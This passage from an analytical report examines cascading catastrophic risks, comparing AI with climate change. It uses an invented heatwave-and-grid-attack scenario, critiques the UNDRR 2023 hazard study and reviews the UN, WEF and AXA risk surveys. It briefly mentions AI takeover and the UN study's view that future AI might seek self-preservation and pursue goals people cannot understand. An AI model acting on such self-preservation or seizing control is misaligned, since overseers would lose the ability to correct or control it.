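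These theories also use the idea of latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if a war stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly. An electricity company that uses AI to run its grid carries a similar risk if its staff have forgotten how to run the grid by hand, and it may not notice until the AI fails.

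Systems with many close connections can fail even when each part works as intended. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such failures "normal accidents". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses Perrow's theory to separate linear from non-linear risks. An AI-assisted biological attack is linear, because each step leads directly to the next. A non-linear risk, such as minor delays setting off a supply chain collapse, may have no single step to block. Loosening the connections, for example by holding larger stocks, can help more.

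### The same reasoning about climate change

Kemp and colleagues reason about warming in much the same way in *Climate Endgame*. Their example of a cyclone that cuts off electricity before a deadly heatwave shows why assessing hazards one at a time can be misleading. Without fans and air conditioning, the same heat kills more people. An assessor who estimated cyclone and heat deaths separately and added them would miss these extra deaths.

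Kemp and colleagues apply the argument to whole societies. They argue that the food and water shortages the CNA Corporation's officers described could combine with economic damage until several systems fail together. Climate change could also hinder recovery from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. They expect a breakdown to begin in one region and spread.

Researchers have measured the early parts of these chains much better than the later ones. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that the yearly chance of harvest losses above 10% in the four largest maize-producing regions rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. No comparable estimates exist for the later steps, from failed harvests to riots and from riots to war. With AI, the early steps are uncertain too, because there is no equivalent of the temperature measurements used in climate research.

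In October 2022, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie objected in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that scientists already pay too much attention to implausible catastrophes. They found that the highest-emission scenarios, which many experts no longer consider realistic, made up about half of all scenario mentions in recent UN reports on climate impacts. They also warned that exaggerated forecasts can do harm, as when predictions of disastrous overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s helped persuade governments to adopt forced sterilization and abortion.

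Kemp and colleagues replied that counting high-emission scenarios is a poor measure of how well researchers have studied catastrophe. Their argument is stronger here, because a study can assume extreme warming and still examine only its direct effects. Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios*. He thought there were more studies of high emissions than Kemp and colleagues had recognized, but agreed that these studies tended to leave out cascading risks.

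Burgess and colleagues note that even under the most pessimistic economic assumptions in common use, income per person more than doubles by 2100 in most countries. Richer societies can afford more hospitals, sea walls and spare food, so their capacity to respond may grow along with the hazards. But economic projections are weak evidence against cascades because, as Kemp and colleagues point out, existing models leave out cascading risks.

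### An illustration: a heatwave, a power cut and false reports

The following case is invented. A city of two million people is in the fifth day of a severe heatwave. Attackers use AI to find a weakness in the electricity company's software and cut the power. Within hours, fake messages made with AI tell residents that the cooling centres have closed and that the tap water is poisoned. Emergency services receive hundreds of realistic but false reports of fires.

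Suppose the heatwave alone would have killed 300 people, the power cut 20 in mild weather, and the false reports nobody in an ordinary week. If all three together kill 1,500 people, their interaction accounts for 1,180 of the deaths. Nobody could divide those deaths neatly between climate change and AI, because preventing either the heatwave or the power cut would have avoided most of them.

The heatwave is the initial hazard, and AI has no part in it. Climate scientists can use attribution methods to test whether warming made it more likely. Cutting emissions would reduce, over decades, the chance of such heat. Shade, insulation and cooler roofs could break the chain sooner by making people less vulnerable before the power fails.

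The power cut is itself a hazard, and it also makes people more vulnerable to the heat. To test this link, researchers could compare deaths in districts that lost power with deaths in similar districts that kept it during the same heatwave. Finding out what AI contributed is harder, because researchers would need to measure how much it helps people attack realistic copies of grid control systems, and investigators would need evidence of how real attackers had used it. If the attackers could have cut the power just as easily without AI, it added nothing at this step. The electricity company could prevent the power cut by fixing its software, or shorten it by keeping staff who can restore power by hand. Generators at hospitals and cooling centres would save lives even if the company did neither.

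An attacker can read a weather forecast and wait for the hottest day, so the heatwave and the attack may not be independent. Ord's doubts about double catastrophes applied to independent disasters. If the attack is timed to the heatwave, a risk assessor who multiplies the chance of one by the chance of the other will underestimate the danger.

False reports weaken the response by sending ambulances to the wrong places and keeping people away from help. An emergency service could test the effect in an exercise by giving some teams AI-made false reports and others none, then timing how long each took to reach the real casualties. Other teams should receive false reports written by people, because rumours spread in disasters long before AI existed. The power cut could strengthen or weaken the effect. It stops people from checking what they hear, but once phones and mobile masts run out of battery,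 fewer people receive the fake messages. Battery radios and neighbours who knock on doors would break the link between false reports and a weaker response.

A local disaster is very far from a global catastrophe. The damage would spread only if many cities failed together, perhaps because their electricity companies all used the same flawed software. It would accumulate only if a city entered its next heatwave weaker than before, with less money or less trust in official warnings. The city might instead be better prepared because it had installed better generators.

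### Objections and replies

A scenario becomes less likely with each uncertain step it requires. If a catastrophe needs six steps and each has an even chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has less than a 2% chance of happening. Readers can miss this when a scenario is as detailed as Kasirzadeh's.

Defenders of cascade theories can reply that the steps are not independent, because in a cascade each failure makes the next more likely. False reports might have a one-in-ten chance of delaying ambulances on an ordinary day, but a six-in-ten chance once the control room has lost power. The chance of the whole sequence depends on how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened. If that figure were 90% for each of the six steps, the whole sequence would have a 53% chance. Both sides use the same arithmetic but disagree about how much each failure raises the chance of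 the next.

There may also be many routes to catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five, including accumulative collapse, preventive war and AI takeover, and argue that several credible, independent risks raise the total probability. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a total of almost 10%. This is a good reason to worry about AI in general, but it does not make any particular route more likely. The total also depends on how many routes have a 1% chance rather than a thousandth of that, and it is easy to think of more routes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that some risks may be anti-correlated. If AI systems turn out to be easy to control, for instance, an AI takeover becomes less likely, but a dictator's misuse of obedient AI may become more likely.

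Harms can also weaken each other. Kemp and colleagues include dampening as well as amplifying feedback in their diagram of a climate cascade. Bales accepts that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that people living through a polycrisis might become more wary of AI. But Bales argues that harmful interactions will probably dominate in scenarios where things go severely wrong. This claim is nearly true by definition, and it does not show how often such scenarios would occur.

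Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local outbreak that quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid is better evidence for rapid spread than for irreversible collapse, because most governments and food supplies kept working during the pandemic, despite a deep recession and the closure of the Suez Canal.

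Hindsight is a further problem, because almost any disaster can look like a cascade afterwards. A historian who knows that an empire fell can usually find a drought, a bad harvest and a revolt to link in sequence. Other empires may have survived the same troubles, but historians study them less. Similarly, Arnscheidt and colleagues note that early warning signals of thresholds have often worked better on past events than on future ones. Kemp and colleagues urge care in drawing lessons from ancient collapses, and propose examining how the effects of similar climate shocks varied with population density, inequality and government.

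Predictions made in advance would be a fairer test of the accumulative hypothesis. If AI is wearing down resilience, hospitals, power companies and emergency services should take longer to recover from shocks of a given size as AI spreads. If recovery times stay the same or get shorter, the hypothesis loses support. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring and computer simulations that could make such tests possible.

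Arnscheidt and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict cascades reliably, because nobody can list every possible outcome, let alone estimate how likely each one is. They recommend building resilience instead, with backups for critical systems and a variety of ways to respond. A spare generator is useful whether the power fails because of a cyclone, a hacker or a faulty AI model. But backups cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and how many are worth paying for depends partly on how likely a cascade is.

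## The UN study that placed AI beside climate change

In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, written for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked disaster specialists which hazards seemed most likely to start a cascade. They selected ten hazards based on the answers, then added climate change and AI, two influences that the specialists had named as missing from the UN's list of hazards.

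The seven authors came from UNDRR, the International Science Council (which represents scientific academies and unions), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, University College London and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organization. They were responding to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had called in 2021 for an effort to identify extreme risks. Until then, UN discussion of the subject had barely mentioned AI. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, part of an online literature review on societal collapse, describes Boyd and Wilson's 2020 search of the UN's digital library. Nuclear war accounted for 69% of the explicit mentions of existential risk they found, while AI received little or no attention.

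### How the survey worked

The authors used a literature review, a survey and two online consultations with experts. The Simon Institute, where the lead author worked, paid for the literature review and the survey.

The survey started from the Hazard Information Profiles, a list of 302 hazards, from avalanches to cyberbullying, that UNDRR and the International Science Council had drawn up so that governments would use the same names and definitions. According to the *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), a hazard qualified only if it could affect a community, if its place and duration could be measured, and if people could prepare for it and respond to it. The compilers left out underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change, as well as cascades and complex human activities that they could not reduce to a few hazards.

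Stauffer and colleagues surveyed specialists in groups linked to UNDRR to learn which hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and how. They used 254 of the responses. Experts commented on the survey's design in September 2022 and on its results in March 2023.

The study scored each hazard by the share of answers that were "yes, this could escalate". All 26 people who answered about international armed conflict said yes, so it scored 100%. Flash floods scored 49%, with 38 people answering yes and 39 no. The study dropped hazards with fewer than five answers and selected the ten with the highest scores.

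The score measures agreement, not danger. A hazard would score 100% if every specialist thought it had a tiny chance of escalating, while one that half of them considered the gravest threat of all might score 50%. The study labels the ten hazards in its table "most reported", and more people picked flash floods than armed conflict.

The score also doesn't show how many people answered. Five unanimous answers produce the same 100% score as 26. If the respondents were a random sample of specialists, 26 unanimous answers would suggest, at 95% confidence, that at least 89% of all specialists agreed, while five would suggest only that at least 55% did. The authors did not publish the scores of the other nine hazards they selected.

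### The ten hazards

| Type | Hazard | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols | Particles from a huge eruption dim the sun and cut food production |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics | A natural or engineered disease overwhelms health care and economies |
| Biological | Antimicrobial resistance | Drugs stop working, so outbreaks become harder to contain |
| Biological | Harmful algal blooms | Algae kill fish and poison seafood |
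| Technological | Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Smoke and soot block sunlight and cause famine |
| Technological | Radiation agents | Accidents or explosions contaminate large areas for years |
| Technological | Infrastructure disruption | Failures of power or communications spread to services that need them |
| Technological | Internet of Things | Attackers exploit connected devices in hospitals, banks or power systems |
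| Social | International armed conflict | A war draws in other countries and may turn nuclear |
| Social | Environmental degradation from conflict | Damaged land and weakened government feed further instability |

The possible harms differ enormously. For nuclear winter, Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that up to five billion people could starve. For algal blooms, they describe dead fish, poisoned seafood and lost income, but never explain how these could kill a tenth of humanity. Some respondents probably had a looser idea of catastrophe than the authors did.

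The study gives a probability for only one of the ten, a very large volcanic eruption, which it puts at one in six per century. That is the chance of the eruption, and most such eruptions might not cause a global catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) shows how easily people can confuse the chance of an eruption with the chance of a catastrophe. It recounts Cassidy and Mani's argument that Ord greatly underestimated the danger when he put the existential risk from volcanoes at one in 10,000. Much of the gap between the two figures arises because Ord was estimating a far rarer outcome.

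### How AI and climate change came in

AI and climate change could not have been among the ten because they were not on the list. Respondents named both as missing. Stauffer and colleagues do not report how many did so or how many would have disagreed, so neither risk has an agreement score to compare with armed conflict's 26 to 0.

The study suggests that AI and climate change were probably absent from the hazard list because each covers a collection of hazards or is still emerging. Climate change was also absent because the compilers had deliberately excluded it. Many of its effects already had their own entries, including heatwaves and sea level rise, which the study mentions as part of what was missing. Specialists had disagreed widely about environmental hazards, and the study suggests that climate change came up because it worsens most of these hazards at once. A specialist might doubt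 that any one of them could cause a global catastrophe but still worry about all of them together.

The study's summary calls AI and climate change "the most transformative processes" that could create, change or amplify other hazards. The survey can't support "most", because nobody scored AI or climate change against other drivers of risk, such as inequality or population growth. It does show that some disaster specialists thought of AI when they considered what was missing from the UN's list.

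### What each does to other hazards

Stauffer and colleagues say climate change affects many of the other hazards. It changes extreme weather, disrupts food supplies and wears down infrastructure. Societies then spend more on keeping things running and have less left for unrelated risks. Climate change, excess nutrients in the water and species introduced by people have also helped harmful algal blooms to spread.

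The authors add that climate change makes both pandemics and volcanic eruptions more likely and more severe. The claim about volcanoes is surprising, and one paper they cite in this passage concerns only how warming changes the behaviour of volcanic particles high in the atmosphere, which affects how much an eruption cools the planet but not how often volcanoes erupt.

The study argues that because AI is a general-purpose technology, usable in almost any field, it could magnify hazards, exposure and vulnerability in many sectors, especially while regulators struggle to understand it. Governments and other groups might use it for autonomous weapons, propaganda and cyberattacks. Software that advises leaders might raise international tensions by mistake, and scientists might misuse AI to create deadlier pathogens. AI might also fail to detect a new outbreak, which would weaken the response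 to a pandemic it had not helped cause.

They expect the danger to be greatest if advanced AI systems control weapons, infrastructure or other major resources. Here they treat AI as a direct hazard rather than a multiplier of other risks. They call it an existential risk "in and of itself", because future systems might improve themselves, try to preserve themselves and pursue goals that people cannot understand. They say respondents identified "AI and its capabilities", including misuse and accidents, as the missing item. That item covers AI both as a multiplier and as a direct hazard, so it is unclear from the survey which one worried respondents.

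A diagram of interactions shows the ten hazards alongside AI and climate change. The authors cite it when they describe climate change as linking many threats, and again when they argue that AI could worsen wars and pandemics. Only the ten hazards had scores, though a reader could easily assume that all twelve items came from the same survey question.

The authors label climate change an "amplifier" and AI a "transformative process". An amplifier presumably makes existing hazards bigger, while a transformative process also changes society and creates new hazards. But they do not define the labels or use them consistently. In their summary, they call both AI and climate change transformative, and in their section on AI, they repeatedly describe it as amplifying other risks.

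The passages differ more clearly in certainty. Most of the claims about climate change are in the present tense, such as "disrupts food systems" and "erodes crucial infrastructure", while most of the specific claims about AI contain "could" or "may". The authors drop this caution when they sum up, writing that AI "amplifies risks across numerous domains".

### How far the finding can be trusted

The UN study gives no strengths or probabilities for the links between hazards, so its diagram, like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph, cannot show how much AI adds to any risk. The study acknowledges that AI has beneficial uses but does not weigh them against the harms.

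The study's specific claims about AI also rest on thin evidence. It cites five works for the claim about deadlier pathogens, including a paper on AI-powered drug discovery, a news article about an AI system that predicts protein structures, and a 2005 paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had nothing to do with AI. One of its sources for the claims about AI in decision-making is an early version of the analysis by Maas and colleagues. The study repeats that argument under the UN's name but does not test it.

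The respondents were well placed to judge the hazards on the list, but a volcanologist, for example, may know no more than other educated people about whether AI helps anyone make a pathogen. Since the list had no entry for AI, the authors had little reason to look for AI specialists. They also do not report how many people they invited, so readers cannot tell whether those who replied were unusually worried about global catastrophes.

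Only about 1% of respondents came from the Middle East, North Africa and Western Asia. People in regions with weak power grids or recent wars might have named different drivers. The literature review had a similar geographic gap. Sundaram and Mani, who wrote the review and co-authored the study, later searched a database of academic papers on existential and global catastrophic risk. Authors in the United States and Britain had contributed to 64.8% of the papers and authors in Africa to 1.1%. The search missed much of the field's work, which circulates in reports, online forums and shared documents.

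Stauffer and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their survey results match the literature, but the match is only partial. Existential Crunch reports that Sepasspour (2023) reviewed 31 books and seven reports to find the global catastrophic risks that writers mention most often. AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and volcanoes appear both on Sepasspour's list and among the survey's ten hazards. The ten also include algal blooms and the Internet of Things, which Sepasspour doesn't list. They leave out asteroids and comets, which Sepasspour does list, even though the UN's list had entries for them. These differences make it less likely that respondents were just repeating the literature, at least about the ten hazards. The survey and the literature agree on AI, but we can't tell how strongly without knowing how many respondents named it.

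Timing may also have influenced the answers. The two consultations took place six months apart, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Respondents may have mentioned AI because it was suddenly in the news. But they were judging much weaker systems than those of 2026. The study's examples were ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Gato, a DeepMind system.

### Shared characteristics and gaps in governance

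Stauffer and colleagues list ten features that dangerous hazards have in common, hoping to help governments prepare for hazards nobody has thought of yet. Such hazards tend to grow exponentially, affect the whole world, spread quickly from one system to another and change societies irreversibly. They overwhelm emergency services, wear away trust between countries, are hard to predict and require governments to act together. Many come from technology, and many are new. The study uses climate change to illustrate global reach and the need for joint action, and AI to illustrate unpredictability.

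The study gives only one or two examples for most features. It does not check each feature against all twelve selected hazards, or compare those hazards with the roughly 290 others on the list. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the features separate dangerous hazards from ordinary ones. Seasonal flu, for example, also grows exponentially and spreads around the world, but societies cope with it every winter.

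The study matches each feature to a weakness in how governments handle risk and illustrates each weakness with a past event. Health agencies recognized the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 too slowly, and more than 11,000 people died. Poor communication between the plant's operator, regulators and the government made the Fukushima nuclear accident worse. In the example closest to AI, from 2011, two research groups made strains of bird flu that spread more easily among mammals before governments had settled how to oversee such work. The study calls this a "pace mismatch" between technology and regulation. None of the ten events involved AI, and by the study's account none was a global catastrophe. The events show that governments have these weaknesses, but not which ones would matter most in a disaster that AI had made worse.

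They mainly recommend that governments pay more attention to the hazards with the greatest potential to escalate, because ordinary risk assessments favour likely, frequent events. They suggest that central government take responsibility for these hazards, since emergency agencies are already busy. They also want researchers to look for "circuit-breaker" actions that could stop a disaster from growing. These aims are sensible, but a government with a limited budget also needs to know how likely each escalation is, which the survey did not cover. None of the closing recommendations deals specifically with AI.

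### What the UN did with the finding

Stauffer and colleagues hoped their results would inform the next version of the hazard list. UNDRR and the International Science Council began revising it in 2023, with help from 330 authors and reviewers. The two organizations released a preliminary list of 282 hazards in June 2025, and UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) gives the final number as 281. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) lists them all, and neither AI nor climate change is among them.

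The revisers almost certainly knew about the 2023 study, because two of its authors, Jenty Kirsch-Wood and Anne-Sophie Stevance, helped lead the revision. The revisers did add other hazards, including space debris, marine heatwaves and tunnel failure. They also reorganized the cyber hazards, adding entries for denial-of-service attacks and attacks through a company's suppliers. After this change, the Internet of Things no longer had its own entry, although Stauffer and colleagues had selected it two years earlier as one of the ten hazards most likely to escalate.

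A good reason to keep multipliers off a list of hazards is that separate entries for AI and climate change could lead officials to count the same deaths twice. Governments use the list to record the effects of disasters. A person who drowns in a flood should be recorded under flooding, whether or not climate change made the rain heavier. If someone used AI to create a virus, the deaths would likewise belong under the disease.

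This reasoning does not cover AI as a direct hazard. If people lost control of an AI system, officials might be able to record a resulting blackout or data breach, but the list has no entry for the loss of control itself. Climate change leaves no such gap because it harms people through heat, storms, floods and other hazards already on the list.

A list could also record multipliers by showing which influences make each hazard worse, and the 2025 revision began to do this. Each profile now has a section on how the hazard relates to others. UNDRR and the International Science Council distinguish triggering, in which one hazard causes another, from amplification, in which one makes another more likely or more severe, as drought does with wildfire. The new diagrams show only triggering. Some profiles mention amplification in the text, but the revisers left most of the work of recording it for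 later. They suggest using the list to identify which hazards climate change influences, partly to help compensate countries for the damage, but make no similar proposal for AI.

UNDRR followed the 2023 study with two online discussions, the first about research and the second about governance. DKKV, a German disaster-reduction organization, advertised the second for 28 November 2023. UNDRR's main report of 2025, the *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction (GAR) 2025*, was on a different subject, the cost of disasters and how to pay for preventing them. It puts direct losses at about $202 billion a year, and the total at more than $2.3 trillion including cascading effects and ecosystem damage. The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* used a new survey on 28 risks instead of building on the 2023 scores.

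AI could still get its own entry. The revisers introduced a numbering system that lets them add hazards without renumbering the rest, and UNDRR and the International Science Council recommend that future reviewers look more closely for emerging hazards.

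## Yearly surveys that rank AI and climate risks

Three large surveys of global risks, run by the United Nations, the World Economic Forum and the insurance company AXA, list AI as a separate risk. All three are perception surveys, in which selected people rate how likely, severe or important they think each risk is. In the 2026 editions, AI ranked from first to thirtieth, while climate change, or the extreme weather it worsens, always ranked in the top four. The UN and the Forum also ask people which risks set off which others. Those answers come closer than the rankings to measuring amplification, because people can rank AI high without thinking it makes other risks worse.

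### The 2026 results

The United Nations released its second *Global Risk Report* in September 2026, based on a survey of 1,300 people in 155 countries. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports that the respondents worked in governments, companies, universities, civil society and international organizations, and answered between 19 February and 24 April. They rated how likely and how severe each of 28 risks was, how soon it might arrive, and how ready multilateral institutions were to handle it, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026).

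Respondents rated inaction on climate change the most important risk. Concern about "AI and frontier technologies" rose sharply from the first edition, for which the United Nations (2024) surveyed more than 1,100 people in 136 countries. In that edition, AI ranked 17th with an importance score of 31.0, compared with 37.2 for climate inaction. The score combined ratings of likelihood and severity. Scores in the middle of the table were close together, and another 1.7 points would have moved AI up to tenth. A modest change of opinion can therefore produce a large change in rank.

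The World Economic Forum, which holds the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, surveyed people between 12 August and 22 September 2025. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), 1,302 people answered questions about 33 risks. About 38% of them worked in business and 24% in universities. They first picked the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". They then rated the likely severity of every risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The ranks for AI and the main environmental risks were:

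| Risk | 2026 | To 2028 | To 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Extreme weather events | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 21 | 26 | 2 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13 | 24 | 3 |
| Natural resource shortages | 14 | 17 | 6 |
| Pollution | 24 | 9 | 10 |

AI climbed 25 places between the two-year and ten-year lists, more than any other risk.

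AXA's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers the next five to ten years. The polling company Ipsos asked 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions, and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries, to rank 20 risks by their potential impact on society. The experts ranked "AI and big data" first and climate change second. AI had come fourth in 2025 and had never led their list before. The public kept climate change first but moved AI from seventh to second. AXA's experts are not specialists in AI or climate. The company described those in the previous edition, *Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), as insurance experts from its own staff and professional networks.

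Respondents had little faith in the institutions that would have to respond to AI. In the UN survey, AI ranked 24th of the 28 risks for preparedness. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) found that only 9% of the experts who placed AI among their top risks thought public authorities were well prepared for it. The figure for climate change was only slightly higher, at 13%. The contrast was sharper among the UN's respondents, who in 2024 rated multilateral institutions better prepared for climate inaction than for any other risk. The two surveys asked about different institutions, and climate change has had its own UN treaty for decades.

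### Why the rankings disagree

Who is surveyed can alone determine whether AI or climate change ranks first. AXA's experts and the public considered the same 20 risks but put these two in opposite order. Insurers have long experience paying for storms and floods but very little paying for damage from AI, so they may worry more about risks they cannot yet price, though AXA's figures don't test that explanation.

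The surveys also define their risks differently. The Forum divides the effects of climate change among extreme weather, changes to Earth systems and other environmental risks, with no entry for climate change itself. The UN lists climate *inaction*, and the equivalent for AI would be something like "failure to regulate AI". AXA combines AI with big data, so people worried mainly about companies collecting personal information could choose that entry too.

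AXA also shortened its list of risks. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) covered 25 risks, and the 2026 survey covered 20, one of which was new, so at least six of the old entries must have been dropped or merged. That probably doesn't explain AI's rise, because the three risks ahead of it in 2025 (climate change, geopolitical instability and cyber risks) were still on the list in 2026, and AI passed all of them.

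The time horizon made a large difference in the Forum's survey, where the same people rated severity over two years and over ten. AXA's horizon of five to ten years is closer to the longer one, on which AI also ranked high. AXA also asks about *emerging* risks, and that wording suits AI, which 54% of the experts who placed it near the top called rapidly emerging. Someone who has heard about global warming for 30 years might hesitate to call it emerging, even if they think it is no less dangerous.

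The scoring method partly explains why AI ranked 8th for 2026 but 30th for the period to 2028. For 2026, each respondent picked a single risk, so a few strongly worried people could give a risk a high rank. AI came eighth with 4% of respondents, or about 50 people. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked lower for the period to 2028 because respondents saw its dangers as "still relatively distant" or as part of other risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. Distance can't be the whole reason, because AI ranked higher for 2026, which was nearer.

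A severity score averages the ratings of everyone who scores the risk. Suppose one person in ten gives AI a 7 and the rest give it a 3. AI then averages 3.4 and ranks below a risk that everybody rates 4, even if nobody would pick that risk as the biggest danger. AXA's method is closer to asking people to pick the biggest dangers. Claims Journal (2024) reported that respondents to an earlier edition ranked their top ten risks, which ignores how low a rating AI would get from those who left it out.

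### How the interconnection maps work

The World Economic Forum publishes a map of its 33 risks, with a circle for each risk and lines between them. To make the map, the Forum showed each respondent ten risks chosen at random. For each risk, respondents could select up to five others that it was likely to trigger. In all, 934 people named at least one such link.

The Forum then counted the answers. On its map, a line is thicker if more respondents named that link, and a circle is larger if respondents named more links to or from that risk. The map leaves out any link that fewer than 25% of respondents named.

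The thickness of a line does not show how strong respondents believe a link is, and neither do the agreement scores in the UN's 2023 study. Even if a fifth of respondents thought AI would double the risk of nuclear war, the map would show no line between the two.

Allowing only five choices especially understates the influence of a risk that worsens many others. Suppose everyone believed that AI worsened the other 32 risks equally, and so picked five of them at random. About 16% of people would name each link, which is below the cut-off, so the map would show AI triggering none of them. A risk with only two or three obvious effects would have thick lines to all of them.

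The circles have a different weakness, because their size combines a risk's causes with its effects. Inequality has the largest circle in the 2026 map, followed by economic downturn. Its circle could be large because inequality worsens many other risks, which would make it a multiplier, or only because many other risks worsen inequality.

In its commentary, the World Economic Forum links AI to misinformation, armed conflict, labour markets and global security. It wrote the commentary with help from 161 experts consulted separately from the survey, so the commentary does not show how many survey respondents made each link. The Forum also describes four "structural forces" behind the risks on its list, including climate change and technological acceleration, and so treats both climate and technology as influences on other risks. It introduced these forces in its 2024 report as a framework for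 analysis, separate from the survey's results.

*World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the UN survey produced a similar network, with 705 connections in 2026. That is about 93% of the 756 possible one-way links among 28 risks. Because respondents linked nearly every risk to nearly every other, a link between AI and pandemics means very little unless it is strong. The strongest link ran from geopolitical tension to large-scale war. Respondents thought resource shortages, economic fragmentation, misinformation and weakening international institutions all add to that tension. allAfrica did not list AI among these influences.

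The UN's 2024 edition compares AI and climate change more clearly, in a table of the ten risks with the strongest connections to their consequences. Geopolitical tension came first with a strength of 155, and climate inaction second with 143. Respondents expected climate inaction to lead to natural hazards, biodiversity loss, natural resource shortages and mass movements of people. AI was not among the ten risks, the weakest of which scored 77, and appears in the table only as a consequence.

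In 2024, the UN's respondents saw climate change as a multiplier of other risks much more readily than they saw AI as one. Part of the gap may come from the survey's list of risks. The UN found that respondents mostly drew their strongest links between risks of the same category, and the list included several risks closely related to climate inaction, such as natural hazards and biodiversity decline. Respondents were also judging the AI of 2024, which could do far less than the systems of 2026.

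### More concern about AI, less about pandemics

New pandemics and "biorisks" (biological dangers that could start an outbreak) fell more in perceived importance between the UN's two surveys than any other risk. Both ranked above AI in 2024. By 2026, they had dropped out of the top ten in every region, while AI had entered the top ten in Europe and North America.

Respondents worried more about AI than in 2024 but less about biorisks. If they believed that AI makes it much easier to create a dangerous pathogen, their worry about biorisks should have risen too, so they may see AI as a separate danger. They may have had other harms in mind, such as the concentration of power among those who control AI, which also worried them more than in 2024.

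But the same reasoning gives a strange answer for climate change. In 2024, respondents named biodiversity decline as one of the main consequences of climate inaction. In 2026, they still rated climate inaction the most important risk, yet biodiversity decline fell 17 places in the ranking of how soon risks would strike, the biggest drop on that list. Importance and timing are separate measures, so the parallel is not exact. But biodiversity decline probably fell because war and economic trouble had come to seem more urgent, not because people had stopped believing that warming harms wildlife.

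The passing of time is an obvious explanation for the decline in concern about pandemics. The UN itself points out that the second survey took place six years after Covid-19 began. Fading memories could lower concern by more than fear of AI-designed pathogens raises it. Some respondents may also have counted the risk of an AI-designed virus under AI rather than pandemics. The UN's results show that AI-assisted pathogens were not prominent enough in most respondents' minds to offset fading memories of Covid, but they don't show whether respondents would accept the link between AI and pandemics if asked.

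The UN may already be able to use individual survey answers to check whether people who rated AI as a grave danger also rated biorisks highly. Since some people rate every risk highly, it would need to compare each answer with that person's average. If a correlation remained, it would suggest that people associate the two dangers, but it would not show which one they think worsens the other.

### Perceptions, news and hidden effects

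None of these ratings is a probability. In the UN's survey, 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war to affect much of humanity within a year, but that share is not an estimate of the chance of war. If every respondent had put the chance of war within a year at 40%, most might sensibly have chosen a later date, and the share could have been close to zero. The Forum's severity scale has no units, so a score of 6 does not mean twice as much harm as a score of 3. Neither survey can therefore provide a baseline or a risk ratio.

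The surveys also use a low threshold for what counts as a global risk. The World Economic Forum includes any event that would harm a "significant proportion" of the world's economy, population or natural resources. A deep recession would qualify, although it would kill far less than a tenth of humanity. Someone who rates AI as severe on this scale may be thinking of mass unemployment rather than a global catastrophe.

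Events in the news can change the answers sharply and quickly. Economic confrontation between countries rose eight places in a year to top the Forum's two-year list, after twelve months of uncertainty over trade policy. Environmental risks have fallen. In the 2022 edition, extreme weather ranked first over two years and failure to act on climate change ranked third, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). By 2026 extreme weather had slipped to fourth. The two-year severity scores of all the environmental risks also fell from the year before, so they did not drop in the ranking only because other risks overtook them.

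Environmental risks did not become less dangerous that year, and the UN report cautions that they may have slipped down its list because they are less visible. Similarly, AXA's ranking does not show whether its experts moved AI from fourth to first because they had learned more about what the technology can do or because they had read about it every day.

Giving AI its own entry also makes its effects on other entries hard to see. AXA reports that energy risks rose in its ranking partly because of growing demand for power, notably from AI. That concern helped put energy fifth among the experts but didn't raise AI's own rank. On the Forum's list for 2028, misinformation ranks second and cyber insecurity sixth, and AI can worsen both. Some respondents might give AI a low score to avoid counting the same harm twice, in which case its 30th place understates the concern. Others might count the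 harm under both entries.

Surveyors could avoid this problem by asking people to rate a risk such as a pandemic or a war twice, once as if AI stopped improving today and once as if it kept improving. The difference between the two ratings would show how much worse people think further AI progress would make that risk. The UN and the Forum have not asked this, though researchers have asked forecasters a similar question about biological risk.

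## Risk assessments by governments and scientific commissions

Governments and scientific bodies also commission assessments, in which a small team reads the research, uses whatever models exist and explains its judgement. The team has to decide where to list risks that involve AI. A virus designed with AI could go under AI, pandemics or both, and the choice affects how large each risk looks and which officials prepare for such a virus.

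### RAND's assessment for the US government

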